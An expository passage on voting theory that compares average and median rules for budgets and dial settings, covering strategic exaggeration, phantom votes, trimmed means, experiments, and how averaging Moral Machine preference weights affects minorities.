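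How could anyone know that the weight is three? *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* explains that gambles can measure how much more a person minds one outcome than another, but that these measurements needn't imply any comparison between people. Some economists conclude such comparisons are meaningless. Harsanyi thinks they exaggerate the difficulty for ordinary pleasures and hardships. We can estimate how other people feel from what we know of their upbringing and experience, although we will make mistakes, especially about people with very different backgrounds from ours.

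In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends these comparisons, drawing on the economist Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest change a person can notice counts as one unit for everybody, someone who notices three times as many steps of discomfort as another person gets three times the weight. This is more precise than guesswork, but it assumes that a barely noticeable change matters equally to everyone.

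For someone who rejects all comparisons between people, the median's one remaining advantage is that a majority supports it against any other setting, which can be established without comparing how much people care. But the same person can't object that the median treats the three badly compared with the seven, because that is also a comparison between people.

### Axioms that single out the average

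In 1973, the economist Michael Intriligator looked for requirements that only the average rule would meet, so that anyone who accepted them would have to accept the average. Applied to budgets, his first requirement is that the rule must always produce a complete budget. The second is that a project must get nothing if everybody gives it nothing. The third is that if one person gives a project more, its share must rise, at the same rate whoever that person is.

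The last axiom does most of the work. If every extra point from anybody adds the same amount *c* to a project's share, starting from zero, the share is *c* times the total of the reports. When all ten people give a project 100, it has to get 100, so *c* is a tenth. That is the average. (This is only a sketch of the argument. Rice found in 1977 that Intriligator's proof was wrong and proposed a fix.)

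An advocate of the median has no reason to accept this axiom. Under the median, if one of the three asks for 90 instead of 80, nothing changes, and that may be just what the group wants. Elkind and colleagues call the axiom "rather esoteric" and offer a different set. In their version, the average is the only rule for three or more projects that meets three requirements:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person submitted which proposal.
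- Score-unanimity: if everyone gives a project the same share, it gets that share.
- Independence: a project's share depends only on what people give that project, and not on how they divide the rest.

The proof builds up the average one person at a time. Suppose one person gives 50 to a park, another gives 50 to a library, and all the remaining money in the ten proposals goes to roads. The axioms require the park and the library to get the same amount, *C*, which leaves 100 − 2*C* for roads. Now the second person moves their 50 from the library to the park. Nobody has changed what they give to roads, so roads still get 100 − 2*C*, and the park must get 2*C*. Each further person who gives the park 50 adds another *C*. When all ten people give the park 50, it must get 50, so *C* is 5, a tenth of what one person gave.

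Even a rule that takes the median for each project can violate score-unanimity. If three people propose (30, 50, 0, 20), (30, 10, 60, 0) and (30, 70, 0, 0) for four projects, the medians are 30, 50, 0 and 0. These add up to only 80, so the rule has to scale them up to total 100, and the first project gets 37.5 although all three people proposed 30.

Independence is easier to dispute. Elkind and colleagues defend it by arguing that it would be unfair to cut a project's share when everyone gave it the same amount as before. But information about the other projects can be useful, and a rule that ignores it may waste money. With only two projects, independence has no effect, because the amount for one determines the amount for the other. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer 38 to 20 on a heating dial.

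### How the average scores on ten axioms

Elkind and colleagues also checked eight rules against ten axioms. Three of the rules extend the average, the median and the midpoint from a dial to a budget with any number of projects. The average works as before, the median's extension minimises the total distance, and the midpoint's extension minimises the largest individual distance. In the table, "No" means the rule fails the axiom for at least some numbers of people and projects.

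| Axiom | Average | Least total distance | Least largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality: no other budget is better for someone and worse for nobody | No | Yes | Yes |
| Range-respect: a project's share lies between the lowest and highest proposals for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score-unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score-representation: if *k* of *n* people each give a project at least *γ*, it gets at least *γk*/*n* | Yes | No | No |
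| Single-minded proportionality: when everyone backs one project, shares match numbers of backers | Yes | No | No |
| Independence | Yes | No | No |
| Score-monotonicity: giving one project more and no other project more never lowers its share | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement: if two groups choose the same budget, they also choose it together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy-proofness | No | Yes | No |
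| Participation: nobody does better by staying away | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The average meets eight of the ten axioms, one more than the rule that minimises total distance. This count depends on which axioms are listed, and a group that knows its members will exaggerate may care more about strategy-proofness than about all the other axioms in the table. Elkind and colleagues suggest that strategy-proofness matters less at a large conference, where people can't easily predict one another's proposals, than in a family or a small organisation.

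The average has its clearest advantage on score-representation. Elkind and colleagues found that, of the eight rules, only the average always meets it. It does so because *k* proposals of at least *γ* contribute at least *γk*/*n* to the mean, even if everyone else proposes zero.

The requirement can be applied to the ten people if the setting is the percentage of a budget that goes to the first of two projects. Three people give the first project 80, so it must get at least 24. Seven people give the second project 80, so it must get at least 56, which leaves at most 44 for the first. The average, 38, is within this range. The median, 20, gives the minority too little, and the midpoint, 50, gives the majority too little. Wagner and Meir's product rule gives 22, just below the range. The target for *p* = 3 is 43.7, just inside it. In this example, the requirement therefore rules out the familiar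 alternatives but still allows targets other than the average.

### When everybody backs one project

The differences are clearest when each person wants the whole budget spent on a single project. Suppose four people want it all spent on a park, three on a library and three on roads. The average gives these projects 40%, 30% and 30% of the budget, in proportion to their support.

Minimising total distance gives the park everything, because each point spent there pleases four people instead of three. The whole budget then goes to a project that six of the ten people gave nothing. On a dial, the same rule's result at least has majority support, but with three projects the rule can give the whole budget to the largest minority's choice. Minimising the largest distance gives each project a third, and would still do this if eight people wanted the park and one person wanted each of the others.

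The product of utilities also gives 40, 30 and 30. Wagner and Meir prove that the product is the only one in the family of rules they study that is always proportional in such cases when there are more than two projects. The group therefore can't use proportionality to choose between the average and the product, and has to compare how they treat people who want a mixture of projects.

### When the average wastes money

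With three or more people and three or more projects, averaging can produce a budget that the group could change to make someone better off and nobody worse off. Elkind and colleagues give an example that works for ten people. One wants the budget split equally between a library and roads, a second wants it split equally between a park and the library, and the other eight want everything spent on roads. The average gives 5% to the park, 10% to the library and 85% to roads. If the group moved the park's 5% to the library, the first person would be happier and nobody else would be worse off, since the second person wants more for both the park and the library.

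The waste in that example is small, but it can be much larger for a minority whose members agree on only part of the budget. Suppose six people want everything spent on roads, while the other four each want 40 for a park and 60 for a different project of their own. The average gives 60 to roads, 16 to the park and 6 to each of the four personal projects. Each of the four gets 22 points of spending that matches their wishes, 16 on the park and 6 on their own project.

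If the group moved the money for all four personal projects to the park, the park would get 40 points. Each of the four would then have 40 points of matching spending instead of 22, and the six would still have 60. Maximizing the product of utilities gives this better budget. Wagner and Meir prove that this rule always meets a condition called average fair share. If a subgroup makes up at least a share α of the people, and its members' proposals have at least a share α of the budget in common, their average satisfaction must be at least α. The four meet both requirements with α at 40%, so their average satisfaction must be at least 40%.

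The average misses the better budget because of independence. It sets the park's share only from what people give the park, so it doesn't account for each personal project having a single supporter, who would be happy for most of that money to go to the park. As a result, the four in this example get little more than half of what they could have had without taking anything from the majority. This problem doesn't arise for a minority that agrees on everything, as the three do on the dial.

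## What happens when people exaggerate to move the average?

So far, all ten people have reported the setting they really want, but the average rule gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. If one of the three asks for 100 instead of 80, the target rises from 38 to 40, which is closer to what that person wants. If one of the seven asks for 0 instead of 20, the target falls from 38 to 36. Once several people do this, the target depends on who exaggerates.

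| Who exaggerates | Reports of the seven | Reports of the three | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 80 | 38 |
| Only the three | 20 | 100 | 44 |
| Only the seven | 0 | 80 | 24 |
| Everybody | 0 | 100 | 30 |

When everybody exaggerates by 20 points, the target falls 8 points below the sincere average, because seven people move their reports down and only three move theirs up. The three end up 50 points from what they want, compared with 42 when everyone is honest and 60 under the median. If the three stay honest while the seven exaggerate, they end up 56 points away, which is their worst result under the average.

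### The average voting game

Renault and Trannoy model averaging as a game. Everyone knows what the others want, they all report at the same time, and each person wants the outcome as close as possible to their ideal point. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports where no one can gain by changing only their own.

To find their best report, a person needs to know only the total of the other nine reports. If that total is *T* and the person reports *r*, the target is (*T* + *r*)/10. Someone who wants the target to be *b* would therefore report 10*b* − *T*. If this number is below 0, their best report is 0, and if it is above 100, their best report is 100.

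If everyone else is honest, the other reports add up to 300 for one of the three. That person would have to report 500 to bring the target to 80, so they report the maximum, 100. For one of the seven, the other reports add up to 360. That person would have to report −160 to bring the target to 20, so they report the minimum, 0.

In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal point is above the outcome reports 100 and everyone whose ideal point is below it reports 0, because anyone reporting a less extreme number could still move the outcome closer to their ideal point. Only a person whose ideal point is exactly the equilibrium outcome may report something in between. *Beyond Outcomes* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2018) works through the case of three people. If the middle person's ideal point is in the central third of the scale, they report three times their ideal point, minus 100, which makes the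 average equal their ideal point. With ideal points of 10, 40 and 90, the reports are 0, 20 and 100, and the average is 40.

Extreme reports also occur in practice. French firms must pay a training tax, but they can choose which schools or training programmes receive it. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, note that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution even though they could split it. This fits the prediction, but a small firm that recruits from one local school might do the same without acting strategically.

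### Why there is only one equilibrium outcome

Renault and Trannoy prove that the game has only one equilibrium outcome. To find it, we rank people from the highest ideal point to the lowest and add up their weights in that order, here 10 points each, until the total is at least as large as the next person's ideal point. The outcome is the smaller of that total and the ideal point of the last person counted.

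In the paper's example, four people with equal weights want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation adds up their weights, starting with the person who wants the highest value, and stops when the total exceeds the value the next person wants. The first person's weight is 0.25, which is less than 0.6, so the second person's weight is added. The total is then 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so the count stops. The outcome is the smaller of this total and the 0.6 that the second person wants, which is 0.5. The two people who want more than 0.5 report 1 and the other two report 0, so the average of the reports is also 0.5.

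For the ten people, the count stops after the three who want 80, because their combined weight is 30 and the next person wants only 20. The outcome is therefore 30.

The same result has a more compact form. Write *b*₁ to *b*ₙ for the ideal points, ranked from highest to lowest, and *W*ᵢ for the combined weight of the first *i* people. The equilibrium outcome is then

*y*\* = median(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ₋₁)

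In the four-person example, the seven numbers are 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, and the middle one is 0.5. For the ten people there are nineteen numbers: seven 20s, three 80s and the weights 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The middle one, the tenth, is 30.

There can't be two equilibrium outcomes, and the reason is easier to see in a large group with equal weights. Everyone who wants more than the outcome reports 100 and everyone else reports 0, so the average is the percentage of people who want more. In equilibrium, this percentage must equal the outcome. As the outcome rises, the percentage who want more can only fall or stay the same, so the two can match at only one point. In the running example, they match at 30, because 30% of the group want more than 30.

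Working together doesn't help either side. Renault and Trannoy cite a proof by Bilodeau that no coalition can improve on the equilibrium for all its members. The seven already report 0 and can't go lower by coordinating, and the three can keep the target at 30 or higher by reporting 100, whatever the seven report. The average is therefore not majority-dominated, even when everyone is strategic.

### What exaggeration does to the average

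Renault and Trannoy defend the sincere average with the axiom that the outcome should stay the same if one person's ideal point goes up and another's goes down by the same amount. Together with the requirement that a unanimous group gets what it wants, this axiom singles out the equal-weight average. They think this gives the average an advantage over the median, because it makes the size of people's differences count.

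In equilibrium, most of that advantage disappears. If one of the three wanted 100 instead of 80, they would still report 100 and the target would still be 30. A person's wish affects the target only by being above or below it, much as under the median. Galton worried about a few cranks, but when everyone reports strategically, they all report the most extreme number the scale allows.

In a large group, exaggeration can move the target by up to a quarter of the scale. Suppose the equilibrium is a fraction *y* of the scale, so that a share *y* of the people want more than *y*. Their sincere average is lowest if those people want barely more than *y* and everyone else wants 0, which gives *y*². It is highest if they want the maximum and everyone else wants just under *y*, which gives 2*y* − *y*². The largest possible gap is slightly smaller when the sincere average is one half, because *y* must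 then lie between about 0.29 and 0.71. This matches Renault and Trannoy's finding that the strategic outcome is within roughly 0.2 of the sincere average in that case.

On a scale of 0 to 100, exaggeration can therefore move a sincere average of 50 by up to 21 points, compared with 8 in the running example. This can happen in an ordinary-looking group. If 71% of the group want a setting just over 71 and the rest want 0, the sincere average is about 50 and the equilibrium is 71. The median would also be about 71, so the average is no better for the 29% than the median.

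### When the average still protects a minority

The formal version of Renault and Trannoy's test for whether averaging protects a minority requires the outcome to lie between the majority's outcome and the ideal point of the minority's median member. If the outcome went past that point, switching to averaging might please only the most extreme members. Renault and Trannoy have political unrest in mind. A minority considering secession would probably decide by a vote of its own members, so its median member's view matters most.

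They also give a condition that is enough to guarantee protection. Express the minority's weight on the same scale as the setting, so that three people in ten have a weight of 30. If this weight lies strictly between the majority outcome and the ideal point of the minority's median member, the switch protects the minority. For the ten people, 30 lies between 20 and 80, so it does. (This is for a minority that wants more than the majority. For one that wants less, measure everything from the other end of the scale.)

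When a group splits into two camps and the members of each share an ideal point, the equilibrium is the median of the majority's ideal point, the minority's ideal point and the minority's weight. The next table keeps the three minority members' ideal point at 80 and varies that of the seven majority members.

| The seven want | Sincere average | Equilibrium | Gain for the three over majority voting |
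|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 38 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 52 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 59 | 50 | 0 |

If the seven want 40, they get exactly 40. The three report 100 each, which contributes 30 points to the average, and the seven add the other 10 by reporting about 14 each. If everyone had reported honestly, the average would have been 52, so exaggeration removes all 12 points that the three would have gained over a majority vote.

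Renault and Trannoy find it reassuring that, whatever a minority's weight, the average starts to help it once the majority outcome becomes extreme enough, which is when the minority is most dissatisfied. That is true, but for a small minority the majority outcome has to be very extreme. If nine people want 20 and one wants 80, the sincere average is 26 and the equilibrium is 20. The dissenter would gain only if the other nine wanted less than 10.

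The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since people outside the minority may also want more than the outcome. Suppose two people want 80, two want 50 and six want 25. The two at 80 have a weight of 20, below the majority outcome of 25. But the two at 50 also report 100, so the equilibrium is 40.

The average can also leave a minority worse off than majority voting would. With equal weights and no limits on reports, the equilibrium always lies between the median and the middle of the scale. Compared with the median, this outcome helps minorities on the side nearer the middle of the scale and hurts those on the other side. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, three people want 90, three want 70 and four want 10. Majority voting would choose the median, 70. Under the average, the six who want more than 60 report 100 and the other four report 0, so the outcome is 60. This moves the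 outcome closer to the four who want 10, but leaves the three who want 90 30 points away instead of 20.

Unequal weights, such as the tax shares in the Canadian school system, can also hurt a minority. If the three people in the running example paid only 15% of the tax, their weight would be 15, which is below 20, and the outcome would be the majority's 20. Renault and Trannoy warn that a poor minority under a progressive tax system may even do worse than under majority voting, because paying a smaller share of the tax gives it less say in how the government spends the money.

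### Caps, floors and permitted reports

A group can limit exaggeration by restricting what people may report. In Spain and Italy, for example, taxpayers can direct only a small share of their income tax to a church.

A cap, or highest permitted report, can stop a few extreme members of a minority from pulling the outcome past what the rest of the minority wants. Suppose six people want 5, two want 10 and two want 90. A majority vote gives 5. If the group uses the average, the two who want 90 report 100 and everyone else reports 0, so the outcome is 20, which is worse than 5 for the two who want 10. With a cap of 50, the two who want 90 can report only 50, and the outcome is 10.

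A floor, or lowest permitted report, helps a minority whose weight is too small for it to gain otherwise. When the seven want 40 and the three want 80, the equilibrium is 40. If nobody may report less than 20, the seven report 20, the three report 100 and the outcome is 44. In this case any floor above about 14.3 raises the outcome, while under majority voting only a floor above 40 would. Renault and Trannoy prove more generally that averaging can protect such a minority with a lower floor than majority voting needs.

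Both limits rule out some outcomes even when everybody wants them. Ten people who all want 80 get 50 if the cap is 50, and ten who all want 0 get 20 if the floor is 20. Renault and Trannoy suggest that a group could fix a floor in its constitution, with the majority giving up some future influence for the sake of social peace. But the right floor depends on the minority's weight and on what people want, and a constitutional rule is hard to adjust when these change.

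Upper and lower limits on what people may report can sometimes undo the effect of exaggeration completely. If the ten people may report only numbers from 20 to 80, the seven report 20 and the three report 80. The outcome is 38, the same as the sincere average, even though everyone still reports the most extreme number allowed. The two averages match exactly only because the limits equal the two camps' ideal points.

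*Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) gives a more general result in favour of limited reports. In its model, each committee member has private information, and what is best for one member can also depend on what the others know. If this information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the set of permitted reports optimally, the average gives higher total welfare than the median for any number of members. With many members, this also holds for a wider class of distributions.

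Rosar's result undermines the common view that strategic behaviour makes the median the better rule. But he judges rules by total welfare, not by how they treat minorities, and his comparison depends on the designer knowing enough about the group to choose the limits well. A sensible range is easy to guess for an office heating dial, but much harder for a budget that will still be in use two generations later.

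### Phantom votes

Another approach is to choose a strategy-proof rule, one under which nobody can gain by lying. The median is the best-known example.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described a family of such rules. The group adds some fixed votes that belong to nobody, called phantom votes, to the real reports and takes the median of them all. Moulin showed that if people like an outcome less the further it is from their ideal point, these rules are strategy-proof. They are also the only strategy-proof rules that treat everyone alike and use only the reported ideal points.

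The result depends on where the phantoms are placed. In a group with an odd number of people, placing half the phantoms at 0 and half at 100 gives the ordinary median, because the two halves cancel out. Placing all the phantoms at 50 gives a result of 50 unless everyone in the group is on the same side of 50.

Suppose we add nine phantoms to the ten people's reports, evenly spaced at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. These are the same numbers as the cumulative weights in the average voting game, so the median of the ten honest reports and the nine phantoms is 30, the same outcome the average gives when everybody exaggerates.

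Now nobody has to exaggerate to reach 30. If one of the seven reports 0 instead of 20, the tenth number in order, and so the outcome, is still 30. If that person reports 100, the outcome rises to 40, which is worse for them. None of the three can raise the outcome by reporting 100, and if one of them reports 0, it falls to 20.

The three also keep their protection. Their reports and the seven phantoms from 30 to 90 are ten of the nineteen numbers, and all ten are at least 30, so the median can't be lower. A group that uses the plain average and expects strategic behaviour could switch to this rule without changing the outcome and would learn what its members really want.

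How a group reaches an outcome may also affect whether people accept it. Louis and colleagues compared the average with a rule under which people approve a range of settings instead of reporting an extreme. Both rules have the same equilibrium outcome. In groups of three, participants first made a decision together, and then each could propose a revision. Their proposals blended what they wanted with what the group had decided. The group's decision had a weight of about 30% after the approval rule and about 10% after the average.

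Under the approval rule, participants had voted for the chosen setting in about 80% of cases. Under the plain average, their reports were typically a third of the scale away from the chosen setting. People seem to feel less bound by a result they have just voted against, so a minority that hopes to keep a compromise in place has a reason to oppose the plain average, even if the two rules have the same target.

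Phantoms work less well when the group has to choose a range, such as the start and end times of an event. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) shows that with an odd number of people, taking the ordinary median of the start times and of the end times is the only rule that is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and never chooses a range when another would be better for someone and worse for no one. With an even number of people, no rule meets all three requirements. Adding phantoms to protect a minority would therefore sometimes produce a range that could be improved for someone without making it worse for anyone else.

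### Phantoms for a budget with several projects

With three or more projects, the separate medians can add up to less than the budget, as in the earlier example, or more than the budget. If three people each split a budget of 100 equally between two of three projects, and each leaves out a different one, every project's median is 50 and the medians total 150.

Freeman and colleagues solved this by moving the phantoms. In one of their rules, a group of ten has eleven phantoms for each project, numbered 0 to 10, which all start at zero. Phantom 0 stays there while the others rise towards the whole budget, phantom 2 twice as fast as phantom 1, phantom 3 three times as fast, and so on. At each moment, the rule takes the median of the ten reports and eleven phantoms for each project. These medians rise with the phantoms, and the rule stops when the medians add up to the budget.

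Suppose four people want the whole budget spent on a park, three on a library and three on roads. The park's reports are six 0s and four 100s, so its median is always phantom 4. The median for the library and for roads is always phantom 3. When phantom 1 reaches 10, the medians are 40, 30 and 30, which add up to 100, so the rule stops. This result equals the average, but nobody could have done better by lying.

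People can't gain overall by lying if they judge a budget by how much money it allocates differently from their ideal budget. A lie could speed up or slow down the phantoms, but the person would lose at least as much on some projects as they gained on others.

The rule can waste money. If two people propose (80, 0, 20) and (80, 20, 0) for three projects, it gives (60, 20, 20), although both wanted 80 for the first project. The only rule of this kind that never wastes money in this way is the one that minimises total distance, and it would give the whole budget to the park in the example above. A group that wants both honest reports and proportional shares therefore has to accept some waste, as it does with the sincere average.

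People are also tempted to exaggerate when they score several options and the group picks one, though phantom votes don't apply directly to that case.

### Trimming the extremes

Sports such as figure skating use a simpler defence called an Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. This is meant to throw out an absurd score from a judge.

In the running example, trimming helps the majority. When everybody exaggerates, three people report 100 and seven report 0. Dropping one report from each end leaves two reports of 100 among eight, so the target falls from 30 to 25. Dropping two from each end would leave one report of 100 among six, an average of 16.7. The seven would find that too low and raise their reports until they got exactly 20.

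Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, prove that this pattern is general. Unless a rule trims every report except the median, people still have a reason to report extremes. The more reports a rule trims, the closer the equilibrium is to what the median voter wants and the further from the centre of the scale. Trimming has the same effect as moving the phantoms outwards. With five people, the plain average corresponds to phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the Olympic mean to phantoms at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100, and the median to two at 0 and two at 100.

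Louis and colleagues then tested this with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each participant earned more the closer the group's choice was to their own assigned number. Each session used only one of the three rules.

| Rule | Average distance from the median voter | Average distance from the centre | Average distance of a report from the person's own ideal |
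|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16.95 | 15.63 | 20.28 |
| Olympic mean | 13.26 | 20.28 | 19.53 |
| Median | 2.30 | 31.05 | 12.54 |

As the theory predicts, the Olympic mean, which trims extreme reports, brought the outcome closer to the median voter than the plain average did. Overall honesty did not differ statistically significantly between the two rules, although participants with the most extreme ideal points exaggerated less under the Olympic mean. Under the median, the middle voters reported numbers only 2.78 points from what they wanted.

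The sizes of these differences are not typical of groups in general, because Louis and colleagues chose sets of ideal points for which the rules should give different results and left out many cases in which the median voter is near the centre and the rules agree. The direction of the effect is still clear. A designer who trims extreme reports to keep the outcome moderate may make it less moderate and leave the minority worse off.

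The participants also didn't exaggerate quite as much as the theory predicts. Under the two averaging rules, the outcomes were best described as a blend of the equilibrium (77%) and the sincere result (23%). If the ten people behaved this way, the average would give a target of about 32.

### Mean against median with three projects

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested a harder decision, in which 120 participants at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean, and the others used a normalised median, which takes the median for each project and then scales the results to fit the budget. Participants first played several rounds knowing only their own ideal budget, and later played some knowing everyone's.

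When the mean decided the outcome, people quickly learned to exaggerate. Where the main equilibrium called for an insincere report, only 5.7% of reports were sincere. In the rounds without information about others, sincere reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of all reports exactly matched the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann expected people to find. That share was much lower in a set-up where some participants had to put all the money on a project that wasn't their favourite.

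The median-based rule produced more honesty, but still only 19% of reports were sincere. Many people whose report made no difference to the outcome didn't bother to tell the truth. The scaling also let some people gain by lying. In one set-up, a person who wanted (20, 20, 60) would get (12.5, 12.5, 75) if everyone was honest, but could get exactly what they wanted by asking for (35, 35, 30). None of the participants in this position worked this out. A rule that people can manipulate in theory may be fairly safe if the right lie is hard to work out, whereas under the mean it is usually obvious.

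The average payoff per round was 39.27 units under the normalised median and 33.33 under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the ideal budgets so that both rules had the same main equilibrium outcome, so the gap comes from how participants behaved. When participants knew everyone's ideal budget, 89% of outcomes under the normalised median were Pareto-optimal, compared with 65% under the mean.

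Part of the difference in payoffs comes from how the experiment paid people. A participant earned 200 units if the outcome was exactly their ideal budget, but only about 42 if it was 20 points away and 27 if it was 40 points away. This favors rules that often give one person exactly what they want, as a median tends to do, over rules that produce compromises. When Puppe and Rollmann compared total distances instead, the median-based rule still did better, but the difference was only just significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people make mistakes that lower their payoffs when they try to exploit the mean, but weaker evidence that the median is better for a group.

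### Do people exaggerate outside the laboratory?

In the laboratory, participants were paid to get their way and could learn over many rounds. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, describe a field experiment without such payments or repeated rounds. In July 2017, they invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to vote by email on real donations. Each of 30 groups of 17 students divided €100 between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden, with half of the groups using the mean and half the median.

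Puppe and Rollmann expected higher turnout under the mean, where every vote is certain to have some effect. Turnout was 29.0% under the mean and 25.9% under the median, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 140 voters in total, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The average voter changed the result by more under the median (€7.90) than under the mean (€4.48), although some votes under the median changed nothing.

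There was little sign of exaggeration. Strategic voting should have made reports more extreme under the mean than under the median, but the two sets of votes had much the same spread. Only five of the 74 voters under the mean said they had reported something other than what they wanted, compared with six of 66 under the median. The average result was about €65 for the workshop under the mean and €70 under the median, again not a significant difference.

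These students had one vote each, knew nothing about the others' wishes and gained no money from the result. Many probably didn't care enough to work out a strategy. But members of a family that argues about the heating every evening know what the others want, feel the result themselves and soon learn which reports work. If they average their reports, the result will probably be closer to 30 than to 38, and anyone who still honestly asks for 80 will lose the most.

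## What happens when averaged preferences choose between options?

When a group sets a heating dial to its average preference of 38, the three members who want 80 get some of the extra heat they asked for. But some decisions have no setting in between. A group that must answer yes or no, or pick one of two rooms, can still average its members' preferences, but it then has to turn the average into a choice, and that step can eliminate the compromise.

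Suppose the ten people vote on a proposal, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Three vote yes and seven vote no, so the average is 0.3. If the group acts only when the average exceeds one half, it doesn't act. If the same people split the same way on a hundred proposals, the three never win, because the average correctly reflects their share each time but never passes the threshold. If they were instead dividing a hundred budgets, the three would direct 30% of the money in each.

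A different threshold doesn't solve this. At 0.25, the three could pass anything they wanted, but they still couldn't block anything the seven wanted.

The group could average ideal points instead of votes. If the heater has only two settings, 20 and 80, the average of 38 is closer to 20, so the group picks 20 and the three get nothing. The result can differ from majority rule. If the seven wanted 40 and the three wanted 100, the average would be 58, so the group would pick 80 even though the seven would prefer 20. The strength of people's wishes can decide which side wins, but one side still gets the setting it prefers and the other doesn't.

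### The Moral Machine proposal

The best-known plan to average preferences and use the result to make decisions came out of the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites Edmond Awad, one of the experiment's designers, as saying that the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive. Awad and others nevertheless proposed using visitors' answers to automate decisions.

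Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues set out the method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which they presented at a conference in 2018. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people and described each option by 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The model has a fitted vector of weights β for each person, with one weight per feature. An option *x* has the score β·*x*, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The model gives the probability that the person prefers *x* to *z* as Φ(β·*x* − β·*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

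Noothigattu and colleagues then took the plain mean of all 1.3 million vectors. In an emergency, a car would score its options with this mean vector and choose the one with the highest score. The averaging happens in advance because the car would have no time to run a million separate models. They intended the method only for cases where the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it.

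Most familiar voting rules, when applied to the summary model, provably choose the option with the highest score. The choice of voting rule may still matter, because the summary has already merged everyone into one set of weights and treats disagreement between two camps only as noise around a single view.

To test the summary, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the winner of a Borda count over preferences sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the two-option comparison measures how well the mean vector reproduces majority decisions. If the same 70% outvoted the same 30% in every dilemma, a summary with a perfect score would never choose what the 30% preferred.

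### When averaging weights does give a compromise

Suppose the ten people have to choose between meeting rooms. The seven care only about light and the three only about quiet. Their weights on (light, quiet) are (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, so the group's mean is (0.7, 0.3).

If one room is a point lighter and the other is two points quieter, the lighter room wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If the other room is three points quieter, the quieter room wins by 0.9 to 0.7. The three people who want quiet get their way whenever the difference in quiet is more than 7/3 times the difference in light. Over many choices this is a compromise, because the three win the disputes in which they have the most at stake.

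Now suppose the only feature is warmth. The seven always want the cooler room and the three always want the warmer one, so their weights are −1 and 1. The mean is −0.4, and the group picks the cooler room every time. The three have shrunk the weight from −1 to −0.4, but this doesn't change which room scores higher, because only the direction of the mean vector affects the choice.

The mean also hides the disagreement, since ten people who all had a weight of −0.4 would produce the same mean. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that a designer needs only one comparison per person to find the option with the highest total welfare, but needs two to learn how unequally people fare. The Moral Machine had about 14 per person, so in principle its data could have shown the spread of opinion that the mean vector leaves out.

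### How often the minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how much a minority loses when a group averages weight vectors. Their model divides the group into a majority and a minority, with the minority making up a share α of the people. Everyone in a camp has the same weight vector, and every vector has length 1. The difference between two randomly chosen options is equally likely to point in any direction.

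If two vectors are at an angle θ, measured in radians, the probability that they rank a random pair of options the same way is

agreement = (π − θ)/π

We can draw the difference between two options as an arrow. A camp prefers the first option if the arrow is within 90° of its own vector, so each camp's preferred arrows fill half of a circle. Two wedges of the circle lie in only one camp's half, and each wedge has an angle of θ, the angle between the two camps' vectors. The camps therefore disagree on 2θ out of 2π, or θ/π of all pairs. When their vectors are 90° apart, they disagree on half of all pairs.

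The mean vector lies between the two camps' vectors. When both camps prefer the same option, that option also scores higher under the mean, so the mean can go against the majority only when the camps disagree. The minority wins a share of these disputes equal to the angle between the majority's vector and the mean, divided by the angle between the two camps' vectors.

The mean for the seven who care about light and the three who care about quiet is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2° from the majority's vector. The two groups' vectors are 90° apart, so the three win 23.2/90 = 25.8% of disputes. The table repeats this calculation for other angles between the groups, keeping the minority at 30%.

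| Angle between the camps | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All pairs on which the result matches the minority's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.7% | 29.6% | 88.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 62.9% |
| 150° | 83.3% | 12.5% | 27.1% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority gets almost its full share when it nearly agrees with the majority, but nothing when the two groups want opposite things, so it loses most when they disagree most often.

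The shortfall arises because the mean is 30% of the way along the straight line between the tips of the two vectors, which isn't 30% of the way round the angle between them. A step along the line turns the direction most at the midpoint, where the line is closest to the centre of the circle, and least near the ends. A minority moves the mean only along the part of the line near the majority's end, so it turns the direction by less than its share. At 180°, the line runs straight through the centre, and the direction doesn't change at all until the minority reaches half the group.

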